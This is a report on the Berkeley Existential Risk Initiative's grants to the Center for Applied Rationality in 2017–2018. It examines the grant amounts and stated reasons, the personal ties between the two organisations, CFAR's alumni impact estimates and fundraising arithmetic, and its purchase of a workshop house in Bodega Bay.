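# BERI's grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, 2017–2018

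## Who were BERI and CFAR, and how did BERI come to make grants?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that supports work on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. Between December 2017 and summer 2018, BERI awarded CFAR about $1.6 million, half of it in a single grant that went toward a workshop venue. Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later became a major private funder of work on artificial intelligence (AI) risks. BERI was less than a year old when it made the first of these grants, and it had not started as a grantmaker. CFAR had announced a year before that first grant that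 it would concentrate on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm.

### CFAR and its turn to AI safety

CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that works on AI safety. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to look for a remedy, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The legal entity was created in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and renamed the Center for Applied Rationality in July 2012. CFAR treats 2012 as its founding year. Its mission page, as reproduced on the EA Forum (2020), lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as founders.

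A rationality workshop is a short residential course in making decisions and carrying them out. Critch, who helped write the early curriculum, says on his personal website that the techniques are based on findings in cognitive science and data from CFAR's previous workshops. Most workshops had around 32 participants, and a few had as many as 60. CFAR counted 909 alumni by July 2017. Participants usually paid to attend the standard introductory course, which CFAR calls the mainline workshop. CFAR also ran AI-related events before 2016. In July 2015 it ran a summer fellows program for MIRI. That same year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, granted it $111,757 for a specialized workshop for promising AI students.

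CFAR's announcement of December 3, 2016 made official a priority that some of its staff had held for years. Salamon's *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) explains that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety and believed such efforts were "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorsed them. Epistemology here means how people, singly and in groups, arrive at their beliefs. If Salamon was right, persuading more people to say that AI is dangerous would achieve little, and it would be better to improve the thinking of the fairly small circle already working on existential risk. CFAR therefore planned to focus on AI and machine-learning researchers and students, people in the effective altruism movement who were choosing careers, and enthusiasts willing to study seriously how thinking works.

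CFAR continued to run public workshops. A commenter replying to the post on CFAR's behalf said the workshops would get less direct focus but probably a similar amount of development time, because CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and still needed the workshop revenue for part of its operating budget.

Many readers disliked the change, including some who cared about AI safety. One had attended a workshop that May partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work on AI the reader doubted. Another suggested founding a new organization for AI-related epistemology and leaving CFAR to pursue rationality for its own sake. A donor, a lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 courses, made the fullest objection in a comment on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016). The donor argued that an organization officially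 committed to one cause will be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that favor that cause. The donor also argued that AI risk offers no feedback. Anyone concerned with global warming can check the average temperature, but nobody outside a small group of experts could tell whether CFAR was making AI safer. The donor did not object to a separate line of seminars for AI researchers, only to making them CFAR's whole mission.

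Another commenter replied that counting seminars would not capture all the value of open commitment. If staff, supporters and participants all know that the others are dedicated to AI safety, they can make plans that depend on one another. Salamon assured readers that CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own starting point, even where its staff thought some of it misleading, and would do nothing that would work less well if students knew the method behind it. Galef and Smith had joined in 2012 intending to build an organization neutral between causes, and Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up".

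The assurances partly address the worry about biased teaching, but they don't address the feedback problem. That problem is serious for anyone deciding whether to fund CFAR, because it pushes them toward indirect evidence and personal judgment. At the end of 2016, Galef stepped down as president and Salamon took her place. Pete Michaud succeeded Salamon as executive director.

### BERI as a service organization

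Andrew Critch created BERI, which incorporated in February 2017, as he was moving from a research post at MIRI to one at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The idea was that universities are slow to hire a web developer or an event organizer, and a small charity outside the university could do it in days. BERI (2017) offered researchers "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support" in its grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. At that point, BERI had only found an event coordinator for CHAI's first conference, when university staff were unavailable, and lent CHAI a contractor to maintain its website.

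BERI had a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. The director, who also had a full-time research job, wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI. He consulted BERI's advisers to vet each task for its impact and for whether somebody else would do it anyway. BERI's mission covered existential risk in general, but it was supporting only people in AI safety because its leaders had experience there.

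The first outside money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-funded grantmaker within Effective Altruism Funds. Critch asked for $50,000. In March 2017 the fund paid $14,838.02, which was all it had, and two other sources made up the difference. In the fund's *March 2017* (2017), the manager relied heavily on knowing Critch to explain the grant, writing that the basic idea made sense and that "I know Critch and believe he can make this happen." The manager did little to check whether someone else would have paid.

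Open Philanthropy followed in July with the $403,890 that BERI had proposed, of which $162,490 was for a year and a half of core operations and $241,400 was for contractors to work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) argues that academic institutions often find it hard to spend flexibly on support services, and that BERI was valuable insofar as it could supply those services to CHAI. The case for the grant did not include passing money on to other charities. BERI's proposal mentioned grants only as something it hoped to make later, when extra funding might let it sponsor visiting researchers or pay for workshops and courses in mathematics and computer science.

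### From services to grants

BERI announced a grants program on September 25, 2017, two months after the Open Philanthropy award, along with its first two grants, $100,000 each to MIRI and FLI. The dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled mainly from BERI's own posts. BERI gave FLI another $50,000 in October and approved $20,000 in November for a conference on AI, ethics and society. On December 1 it added an experimental program of computing grants.

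In December 2017 Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants program, roughly twelve times what Open Philanthropy had provided that summer. This allowed BERI to act as a substantial funder. That month it gave MIRI another $100,000, which put it among the largest donors MIRI (2018) named for a fundraiser that brought in $2.5 million. BERI also made its first grant to CFAR in December, followed by the much larger venue grant in January.

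Tallinn may have given through such a young charity because BERI was small enough to decide quickly and had few restrictions on what it could fund. This is an inference from BERI's proposal, not Tallinn's own account. The same qualities left much to the judgment of whoever ran BERI.

In response to its new size, BERI incorporated a separate body in January 2018, the BERI Support Fund, which was meant to bring more oversight to grantmaking. Rice's entry on the fund has a bracketed "how?" after that description and doesn't explain what powers the fund had or who could overrule whom.

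BERI published a procedure for grants to individuals. When it opened a round of project grants in June 2018, with a budget of $750,000, it promised an anonymous selection committee of at least three people, each with a year or more of leadership, management or research experience at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. At least 21% of the committee would come from outside BERI, which means at least one outsider on a committee of three or four and two on a committee of five. The members would rank the applications and fund them from the top until the money ran out. These rules did not cover organizational grants, BERI's term for awards to other organizations, and no comparable rules for that program have come to light. BERI did, however, describe Critch as instrumental in making the grants that Tallinn's donations paid for.

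The arrangement lasted about two years. By August 2019 BERI had announced that it would hand over its role in Tallinn's charitable giving to teams and processes outside BERI. Critch was to oversee the hand-off, and BERI expected him to keep advising Tallinn independently. One successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's organizational grants program, money that had again come from Tallinn.

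SFF works differently from the early BERI. It collects applications and has a changing group of independent assessors recommend grants, which donors then pay. The sums have also grown greatly, and SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million from Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in its main round for 2026. BERI returned to serving university research groups, and Sawyer Bernath ran it from 2020. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

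### Personal ties and oversight

Critch writes on his website that he co-founded CFAR between 2011 and 2012, while finishing his doctorate, and that in September 2013 he took leave from a postdoctoral position in mathematics to build and expand it. His résumé lists him as co-founder and curriculum developer from 2012 to 2014. He then spent a year as an algorithmic stock trader, and was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. When BERI made its first grant to CFAR, he had been out of his listed role there for about three years. On his website, he calls CFAR's workshops the best education per dollar he has seen.

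The overlap extended beyond CFAR. Critch had worked until that year at MIRI, which received one of BERI's first two grants, and he was then working at CHAI, BERI's first client. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. A funder who has worked inside an organization knows things about it that an outsider would take months to learn, but is also badly placed to notice its faults.

Salamon also took a role at BERI. On April 7, 2018, BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative (BAXCI), which she would manage as a BERI volunteer while remaining at CFAR. The announcement included no specific plans for BAXCI. By that date BERI had awarded CFAR about $1 million, including the venue grant, so her position at BERI cannot have influenced those decisions. It did overlap with BERI's later grants, which continued into the summer.

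On October 19, 2017, less than a month after the grants program opened, Critch published a post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and oversight. The part on ethics drew on two essays from his personal site about what he calls "deserving trust." *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* (2017) starts from a puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts $1 million in one box only if he foresees that the player will take that box alone and leave a second box, which holds $1,000. A player disposed to take both never gets the million. Critch argues that people who extend trust resemble the predictor because they offer an opportunity after judging how the other person will behave, and that this gives the recipient a reason to honor the trust even when breaking it wouldn't hurt their reputation. In the second essay, from May 2017, he applied the idea to his own work, saying he wanted it to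 deserve the trust of the institutions that had empowered it.

This is a demanding personal standard but a weak control on grantmaking, because the person who makes the decision also checks it. Formal rules are meant to provide an outside check, and BERI has some. Its *Transparency* page lists a code of conduct for employees and contractors, the charity's yearly tax filings, and bylaws that include a conflict-of-interest policy. The page's donor list is dated July 2025 and the policy is undated, so the page doesn't show which rules applied in 2017 and 2018.

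No evidence has emerged that Critch recused himself from the decisions on CFAR, or that anyone reviewed his or Salamon's ties as a possible conflict of interest. This is not evidence of misconduct, since boards usually record such matters in minutes they don't have to publish, and Critch's résumé lists no position at CFAR after 2014.

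## How much did BERI give CFAR, and what reasons were stated?

BERI awarded CFAR $1.6 million in four grants between December 2017 and August 2018. Issa Rice's timeline on Timelines Wiki lists the first three, citing BERI's activity updates. Its latest entry is from April 2018, before the fourth grant, which CFAR (2018) announced in a newsletter written around August 10. CFAR also reported the venue grant in an early 2018 letter from Pete Michaud, its departing executive director.

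| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $100,000 | None listed | Timelines Wiki, citing BERI's December update |
| January 2018 | $800,000 | General support, to help CFAR buy a permanent venue | Timelines Wiki, citing BERI's January update; CFAR |
| February or March 2018 | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 | Timelines Wiki, citing BERI's February and March update |
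| Announced August 2018 | $600,000 over two years | Unrestricted, toward a shared goal of reducing risk from dangerous technologies | CFAR |

CFAR described the $800,000 in several of its own documents, but the evidence for the December grant comes only from Rice's timeline. Michaud's letter covered that winter's good financial news but did not mention the grant. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since Rice cites BERI's update for that month, but a second source would help confirm it.

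LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning, with much discussion of AI, and LessWrong 2.0 was its rebuilt version. The LessWrong grant needs separate treatment because, although the site was legally part of CFAR, a later CFAR overview of its finances described LessWrong as independently funded and managed, and left it out of all the figures. CFAR did the same with two summer programs for teenagers, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) and its European sister program. Other funders also gave to these projects through CFAR. In 2018, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to CFAR of $560,000 over two years for SPARC.

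BERI therefore awarded $1.6 million to CFAR as a legal entity, or $1.5 million excluding LessWrong. The smaller figure is better for discussing CFAR's own programs.

### Checking the total against CFAR's accounts

CFAR received about $2.2 million in 2018, according to its overview, and half of that, about $1.1 million, was general support from BERI. The venue grant accounts for $800,000 of BERI's support. The remaining $300,000 is half of the $600,000 that BERI had promised over two years, so CFAR probably received the first of two equal instalments in 2018. This is an inference, because the overview contains neither a payment schedule nor an exact figure for BERI.

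Rounding allows some other readings. If the December 2017 grant reached CFAR's bank account only in January, BERI's contribution for 2018 would be $1.2 million, or 55% of revenue, which an informal overview might still call half. Counting the whole $600,000 in 2018 fits less well, since it would make BERI's contribution $1.4 million, or 64%. Under US accounting rules, a charity generally records an unconditional multi-year pledge in full in the year the donor makes it. The overview seems instead to count money when it arrived, so CFAR's 2018 tax filing could show a higher figure without contradicting the overview.

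CFAR's 2019 income is consistent with a second instalment from BERI. By December 1 of that year, CFAR had received about $1.5 million, 84% of it (roughly $1.26 million) from grants. Open Philanthropy was giving about $500,000 a year. LTFF granted $150,000 and recommended another grant of the same size, which an anonymous donor paid. That leaves around $460,000 from BERI, SFF and any other grantmakers, enough to include $300,000 from BERI. CFAR named BERI among its main sources of grants that year but did not publish the amount.

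Impala, a website that compiles data on charities and their funders, puts BERI's grants to CFAR at $1.7 million, or 20% of the BERI grants it has matched to recipients. It gives no years or breakdown. The $1.6 million figure, which includes the LessWrong money, is the right comparison because a charity's tax filing lists grants by legal recipient, so that money would normally appear under CFAR.

Rounding alone cannot explain the gap, which must be at least $50,000 if both figures are right. BERI may have made another grant after Rice's timeline ended, or given money to another project housed in CFAR. Impala's figure may also be wrong. One answer on its page puts the number of BERI's grants in 2024 at about 5, and another puts the number of grantees that year at about 20.

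Schedule I of BERI's Form 990, the yearly return that US charities file with the tax authority, could settle this. There, a charity lists each domestic organization to which it gave more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose. BERI publishes its yearly returns, and CFAR's *Official Records* lists CFAR's returns for every year from 2012 to 2022. BERI also lists financial statements for 2017 and for 2019 through 2023, but none for 2018, when it awarded most of the CFAR money. Until the difference is resolved, $1.6 million is the better figure to use because each part of it has a date and a source.

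### The size of the awards

CFAR received far more than BERI's other early grantees. Timelines Wiki lists nine grants that BERI made to organizations between September 2017 and March 2018, worth $1.375 million in total. CFAR's three grants came to $1 million, nearly three-quarters of that total. MIRI received $200,000 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that runs AI conferences, received $25,000 in two grants, the second of which was $5,000 for a spring symposium on ethics and safety.

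BERI awarded CFAR more in about nine months than it has given in total to MIRI, the older organization and the one more directly engaged in AI safety research. MIRI (2019) announced $600,000 from BERI, and MIRI's *April 2020 newsletter* (2020) reported another $300,000. Together with the two grants from 2017, these make $1.1 million. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists BERI's all-time total as $1,101,000, so for MIRI the announced grants and the recorded total agree almost exactly.

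BERI gave more to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that money was to be passed on to other organizations. BERI's grants to individuals were much smaller. Grantable's *Project Grants Program* lists 18 awards from the 2018 round, totaling $799,465, slightly less than the venue grant alone.

The four CFAR awards add up to about a third of Tallinn's $5 million gift of December 2017. BERI also received two unrestricted donations of $100,000 that month, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation, so the CFAR grants are more safely described as mainly Tallinn's money than as entirely his.

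The awards were just as large by CFAR's standards. CFAR's winter fundraiser, its most successful ever according to Michaud's letter, raised $768,000 from individual donors, a little less than BERI gave for the venue. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) records a renewal of $1 million over two years, made in the same month as the venue grant. LTFF added $174,021 that summer. On the instalment reading, BERI gave more than twice as much as Open Philanthropy in 2018 and supplied perhaps a fifth of CFAR's income in 2019.

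These amounts cover different periods, so adding them up would overstate CFAR's income for 2018. BERI gave about $1.1 million of the $2.2 million, Open Philanthropy $500,000 and LTFF $174,021, which leaves only about $430,000 for individual donations and workshop fees combined. Much of the $768,000 must therefore have arrived before the new year, while the fundraiser was still running.

### The reasons given

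BERI's public reasons are very short for grants of this size. Rice's timeline lists no purpose for the December 2017 award. The LessWrong entry gives a purpose, developing the site, but not BERI's reason for funding it.

The venue grant is described as general support, which a charity may spend on any part of its work, but also as funding for a down payment on one particular purchase. CFAR also used both descriptions, counting the $800,000 as general support while explaining that BERI granted it to fund the down payment. BERI may have known about the planned purchase and expected CFAR to go ahead with it, without binding CFAR to do so. The grant agreement would show whether CFAR could have kept the money if the sale had fallen through. In the end, CFAR announced in its spring newsletter that it had bought the property with BERI's help.

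The closest thing to a statement of aims came with the $600,000. In the August newsletter, CFAR wrote that it would use the money in various ways to pursue a goal it shared with BERI, "reducing risk from technologies that may pose significant civilization-scale dangers." CFAR quoted those words without naming their source. They differ from the mission in BERI's 2017 proposal, to improve civilization's "long-term prospects for survival and flourishing," so they may come from correspondence about the grant.

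The quoted goal does not mention AI. AI is an obvious example of such a technology, but engineered viruses would fit the description too. In the newsletter's next item, about the LTFF grant, CFAR quoted a mission that singles out risks "relating to advanced artificial intelligence."

A shared goal is a weak reason for a grant, since BERI presumably shared that goal with every organization it funded. It doesn't explain why BERI expected CFAR to make progress toward the goal, or why $600,000 was the right amount.

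As far as the available descriptions show, none of the four awards was restricted to workshops. One was for a website, and another helped buy a workshop venue. CFAR could spend the unrestricted $600,000 on workshops, salaries or research. BERI's money supported workshops indirectly, since a venue makes them easier to run, but the evidence doesn't show that BERI paid for a program of AI safety workshops.

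The evidence that BERI made these grants for a purpose connected with AI is circumstantial but fairly strong. Both organizations were concentrating on AI safety by 2017. A funder in BERI's position would very likely have hoped that CFAR would do what funders call field-building, by drawing capable people into AI safety or improving the thinking of those already there. But BERI is not known to have given this as the reason for any of the grants, so field-building is at most their implied purpose.

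BERI told individuals applying to its 2018 project grants round that it was open to any idea, provided they could explain how the project would contribute to BERI's aims. CFAR may well have given BERI such an explanation in private. Open Philanthropy published a page about its own grant to CFAR, including the standard by which it would judge the results, but no comparable page from BERI has surfaced. Rice's entries are about a line each, and the original updates may contain a little more. Nothing now known amounts to an argument for choosing CFAR over other uses of the money.

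BERI credited Andrew Critch with a role in making the grants, so he is the person most likely to know what that argument was. He praises CFAR's workshops on his website, which is the closest thing to a reason from inside BERI, but this is a personal endorsement and does not mention the grants.

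## What did CFAR run and buy, and what evidence did it offer of its effect on AI safety?

In December 2017, while CFAR was waiting to hear about funding for its venue, it published documents making its case for support. It had surveyed its alumni and concluded that its AI programs did about three times as much good per person as its ordinary workshops, and it argued that owning a building would let it run many more of them. There is no evidence that BERI relied on these documents, but they are the fullest account of what a funder could have expected that winter.

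### The programs

The mainline workshop lasted four and a half days. It taught techniques such as "double crux," in which two people who disagree look for an underlying question whose answer would change both their minds. A ticket to one September workshop cost $3,900, and CFAR offered about 25 places and limited financial aid. CFAR held five mainline workshops between February and May 2017, one in Seattle that June led by newly trained instructors, and three in October, two of them in Prague (CFAR 2017). It also began an advanced course for alumni.

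The AI programs had narrower audiences. The AI Summer Fellows Program prepared people for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. CFAR had run a similar program, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, at MIRI's request in 2015 and 2016. MIRI did not need one in 2017, so CFAR ran the program alone that September, and MIRI rejoined in 2018. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) describes that year's 14-day program, in which 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers attempted research, practiced double crux and heard visiting researchers, including Andrew Critch, describe their work.

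Workshops on AI Safety Strategy were for people who wanted to affect AI safety without doing original technical research. CFAR for Machine Learning researchers, held in September 2016, was meant to make participants think more carefully about the effects of AI, but CFAR later found it hard to tell whether it had worked.

In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI added AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a four-day workshop for highly skilled programmers, mathematicians and physicists. Roughly half the material covered rationality and half covered alignment, and applicants needed no experience with either. According to CFAR's *January Newsletter* (2019), the organizers hoped to recruit for MIRI, build a wider community of computer scientists who understood the alignment problem, and improve CFAR's own curriculum.

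CFAR's special programs were usually free, because it wanted able people to come whether or not they could pay, so the programs depended on donations. Salamon argued at the end of 2017 that the good CFAR did increased almost linearly with the number of free programs it ran, since those could focus on AI. One reader replied that CFAR should sell as many mainline workshops as it could fill, so that it could grow without donors. Another answered that pursuing fees would push CFAR toward rich clients and away from the people most worth teaching.

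CFAR staff also helped at two separately funded summer camps for teenagers, SPARC in California and its European sister program, ESPR. The camps taught mathematics, computer science and reasoning. ESPR met in London in 2017 and in Scotland in 2018, and became an independent organization in 2019.

### The 2017 impact report

CFAR surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and sent out a fuller version in June 2017. It asked whether their positive impact on the world had grown because of CFAR, what they were doing differently, and how CFAR had affected the change. Staff then judged whether each person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They counted anyone who met all three as having an "increase in expected impact," or IEI.

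Future work could count if the person was taking concrete steps toward it. Donors qualified by giving at least $5,000 to effective charities or planning to give 5% of their income. The $5,000 had to be more than they had given before, and more than they would have given without CFAR.

CFAR identified an IEI in 159 of its 894 alumni (18%). Only some of them had a clear connection to AI safety. Fifteen had worked at or with MIRI, and 28 had taken steps toward a technical career in AI safety but had no job in the field or record of relevant work. Another 19 had worked with other organizations in AI or effective altruism, including the AI company DeepMind and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Donors were the largest category, with 32 people. Thirteen had worked with CFAR itself or the student camps.

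About half the alumni did not answer the survey. Of those who did, CFAR counted about a quarter as having no IEI because they had given too little information. The true number could be higher than 159, but people whom CFAR had helped were probably more likely to answer, so doubling the figure to account for those who didn't would overstate the number. CFAR's own staff did the coding, mostly from what alumni wrote about themselves. A commenter on CFAR's review of the year noted that the report's list of limitations omitted the unreliability of self-reports.

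A simple count gives someone who donates $5,000 to a nonprofit the same weight as its founder, so CFAR also rated the size of each IEI on a scale from 0.1 to 10. By this measure, participants in the AI-focused programs (the summer fellows program, the strategy workshops and the machine-learning workshop) gained about 3.3 times as much as participants in mainline workshops.

Many alumni had attended more than one program, and CFAR had no easy way to divide the credit between programs, so it calculated the ratio twice and averaged the results to get the 3.3. One calculation gave every program full credit for each attendee's IEI, counting a person who had attended four programs four times, and produced a ratio of 3.7. The other gave all the credit to the first program a person attended and produced 2.9.

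Neither calculation accounts for differences between the people who attended the two kinds of program. In the survey, 32% of alumni who were already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community had an IEI, compared with 14% of the rest. If most participants in the AI programs were already involved, the programs' average would be higher even if a mainline workshop would have helped those participants just as much.

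Repeat attendance has a similar problem. Of the people with an IEI, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of other respondents. CFAR warned that enthusiasm might explain both attendance and impact. Its staff also influenced who came back. In late 2025, Salamon recalled in a piece for CFAR that she had mostly judged which participants were worth inviting back by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate, or help spread the community's culture.

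The 3.3 is still of some use to a funder despite selection. If free AI programs attracted promising people who would never have paid for a mainline workshop, running more of them could do more good, as long as more such people remained. The figure cannot show how many did.

### The 22 profiles

In July 2017, CFAR also asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews. Two did not reply or did not want a profile, and CFAR dropped five whose paths it did not seem to have affected much. The remaining 22 cases can illustrate how CFAR helped people but not how often, because CFAR chose them partly for signs that it had helped. CFAR acknowledged that this method would also tend to miss anyone it had drawn away from better work.

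To avoid polite agreement, the interviewers asked each person what a "counterfactual you" who had never encountered CFAR would be doing. The natural way for people to flatter themselves was to say they would be doing something valuable, which would count against CFAR. The interviewers also asked about other influences. CFAR judged that for 13 of the 22 people, the increase in expected impact was worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruism organization. It kept the profiles private, so outsiders could not check that judgment.

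Twelve of the 22 people profiled worked on AI safety, nine of them in technical roles. All 12 knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight. Some had already collaborated with MIRI. CFAR's staff had recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. The profiles are therefore poor evidence that CFAR introduced people to AI safety. They are more consistent with CFAR helping interested people commit to the field or reach it sooner.

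In January 2017, CFAR published a set of case studies in which some named alumni estimated how it had affected their careers (CFAR 2017). Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, had made progress on MIRI's research problems before he attended the 2015 summer program. Afterward he finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead. Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, thought she would probably have ended up there anyway, but put the chance that she would not have at between 10% and 50%. Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%.

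If these guesses are roughly right, CFAR made a real difference, but a funder who credited it with three whole research careers would greatly overstate its effect.

The best evidence for the AI-focused programs comes from the nine technical researchers. Four of them found one of these programs the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR, although only about one in nine CFAR programs focused on AI. But four people are a very small sample, and future AI researchers were the most likely to attend these programs anyway.

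The January case studies also show that Jaan Tallinn was a CFAR alumnus. He attended a workshop in March 2013, and CFAR claimed some credit for the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded the next year. When his money paid for BERI's grants, Tallinn could therefore draw on his own experience of CFAR as well as its statistics.

### The calculation behind the venue

Pete Michaud used the 3.3 figure in CFAR's appeal to donors that December, setting the impact of a mainline workshop at 1 and that of a special program at 3.3. Special programs had made up about 20% of CFAR's programs, for an average impact of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.46. In his ideal schedule for 2018, their share would rise to 89%, and he gave the new average as 3.02 (the rounded shares give 3.05). The average participant would therefore gain about twice as much as before (3.02 / 1.46 = 2.07). CFAR also planned 16 programs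 for newcomers instead of 12, which would multiply the total by 1.33 and bring it to 2.75 times the impact of 2017.

That is an increase of 175%. CFAR stated it as 275%, and presented the 2.07 as a 207% improvement when it was 107%. Elsewhere in the appeal, Michaud correctly described the change as almost threefold. He also made a mistake that weakened his case. He expected CFAR to achieve about 55% of the ideal impact if the fundraiser only matched the previous year's. That would make the ideal about 82% better than the fallback, but he told donors it would be 45% better. These mistakes look like slips with percentages rather than an attempt to inflate the result.

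The assumptions matter more than the slips. Of the 16 newcomer programs, two appear to have been mainline workshops, eight were the summer fellows program and strategy workshops, and six were pilots and new workshops on existential risk. Michaud acknowledged that he had grouped unproven programs with proven ones. He found that the answer barely changed when he gave the unproven ones a slightly lower multiplier of about 3, but that number was also a guess.

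He also assumed that the seventh strategy workshop of the year would do as much good as the first. He wrote that CFAR might run out of its best candidates but would also get better with practice, and he called this "a wash." For readers who disagreed, he suggested multiplying the impact by about 0.8. The table shows how the ratio of 2018's total to 2017's depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Impact in 2018 as a multiple of 2017 |
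|---|---|
| None (CFAR's own figures) | 2.75 |
| AI programs have 2.9 times the impact of mainline workshops | 2.6 |
| Later participants are less promising (the 0.8 adjustment) | 2.2 |
| CFAR runs no more programs than in 2017 | 2.07 |
| The six unproven programs do only as much good as mainline workshops | 2.0 |
| Special programs do no more good than mainline workshops | 1.33 |

CFAR thought the ratio of 3.3 was conservative, because its scale allowed at most a hundredfold difference between alumni and it believed the real differences were larger. A wider scale could have raised the ratio, but it would also have made the result depend on CFAR's guesses about a handful of people.

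CFAR also risked not filling the extra places. It had tried to run six mainline workshops in a row in early 2017 and filled only five, though Michaud expected free programs to be easier to fill.

### Buying the house in Bodega Bay

The financial argument for a venue was simpler and stronger. CFAR had taken in about $1.5 million that year and spent almost $500,000 renting workshop space for about ten days a month (CFAR 2017). After searching for more than a year, it had agreed terms for the Bay Hill Mansion, a former bed and breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. It expected the mortgage and maintenance to cost at most about $10,000 a month, and to have use of the building every day.

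CFAR estimated the saving at $380,000 a year. At that rate, the savings would cover an $800,000 down payment in a little over two years, not counting renovation costs. CFAR also gave a higher estimate of about $600,000 a year, but this included staff time and the rent on additional workshops that it might not have held without the house.

CFAR hoped that an institution would give about $800,000 for the down payment on a building. Without that grant, it might have had to lease one even if its fundraiser succeeded. At the end of December, CFAR (2017) warned alumni that problems with financing or permits could still prevent the purchase. BERI's grant in January removed the main obstacle. But CFAR's *Fundraising and Leadership Updates* told supporters that the house would not be ready until June or July, although CFAR had planned to move in near the start of the year.

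CFAR spent about $2.6 million in 2018, roughly $400,000 more than it received. About 40%, or just over $1 million, went to buying and renovating the house. If CFAR put all of BERI's $800,000 into the down payment, the renovation and other purchase costs came to about $240,000. Salaries were about a quarter of the total, and programs and operating expenses made up the rest.

The first event in the house was that summer's MIRI Summer Fellows Program. In September, CFAR held its first mainline workshop there, with 29 participants, who rated the logistics above the average rating for earlier workshops. The regular AIRCS workshops took place there too, so BERI's money did provide a venue for AI safety programs.

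### What CFAR ran in 2018 and 2019

CFAR got the money it had asked for. Individual donations slightly exceeded the $740,000 in Michaud's ideal budget, and CFAR also received the venue grant and the institutional support it had hoped for. But it did not grow as he had forecast. CFAR (2019) reported that its total workshop days had stayed roughly constant for three years. Workshop days are a different measure from the number of newcomers, but a constant total is hard to reconcile with a one-third increase in programs.

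The late move explains some of this for 2018, but not for 2019. Michaud had called the venue CFAR's "single biggest bottleneck," but staff time may have been a tighter constraint. A house makes workshops cheaper and easier to set up, but staff still have to teach them. By the end of 2019 CFAR had considerably fewer staff than in 2017 and 2018. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left since CFAR began, five cited burnout as a substantial reason. Nearly a quarter of CFAR's workshop days in 2018 and 2019 were in Europe, where the house could not host them.

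CFAR's mix of programs did shift toward AI, but not as planned. Michaud had wanted seven strategy workshops for people outside technical research. CFAR instead put about a third of its staff time into AIRCS, a program to find technical researchers. Timelines Wiki counts eight AIRCS workshops in 2018. With AIRCS and the summer fellows program, about half of CFAR's workshop output went to technical safety recruiting and training. MIRI reimbursed CFAR for part of the cost of both programs, so BERI's grants were not their only support.

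CFAR calculated the 3.3 before AIRCS existed, so that figure is not evidence of AIRCS's effect. In August 2019, CFAR reported that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. By December, CFAR counted 12 who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, three of whom had since left those positions. CFAR believed that AIRCS had played "a non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 cases. The share credited to AIRCS rose from about half to three-quarters, perhaps partly because "non-trivial" is a lower bar than "substantial."

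CFAR also looked at 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and two university groups. Thirty-eight had attended some kind of workshop, and CFAR thought workshops had played a non-trivial part in at least 15 of their careers. This count is more useful than the 2017 one because it covers people who already had research jobs, but it depends on the same kind of judgment. CFAR conceded that neither its staff nor its participants were good at predicting what would otherwise have happened. It added that the benefits had gone disproportionately to MIRI, so anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should also think less of CFAR's impact.

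### The house after 2020

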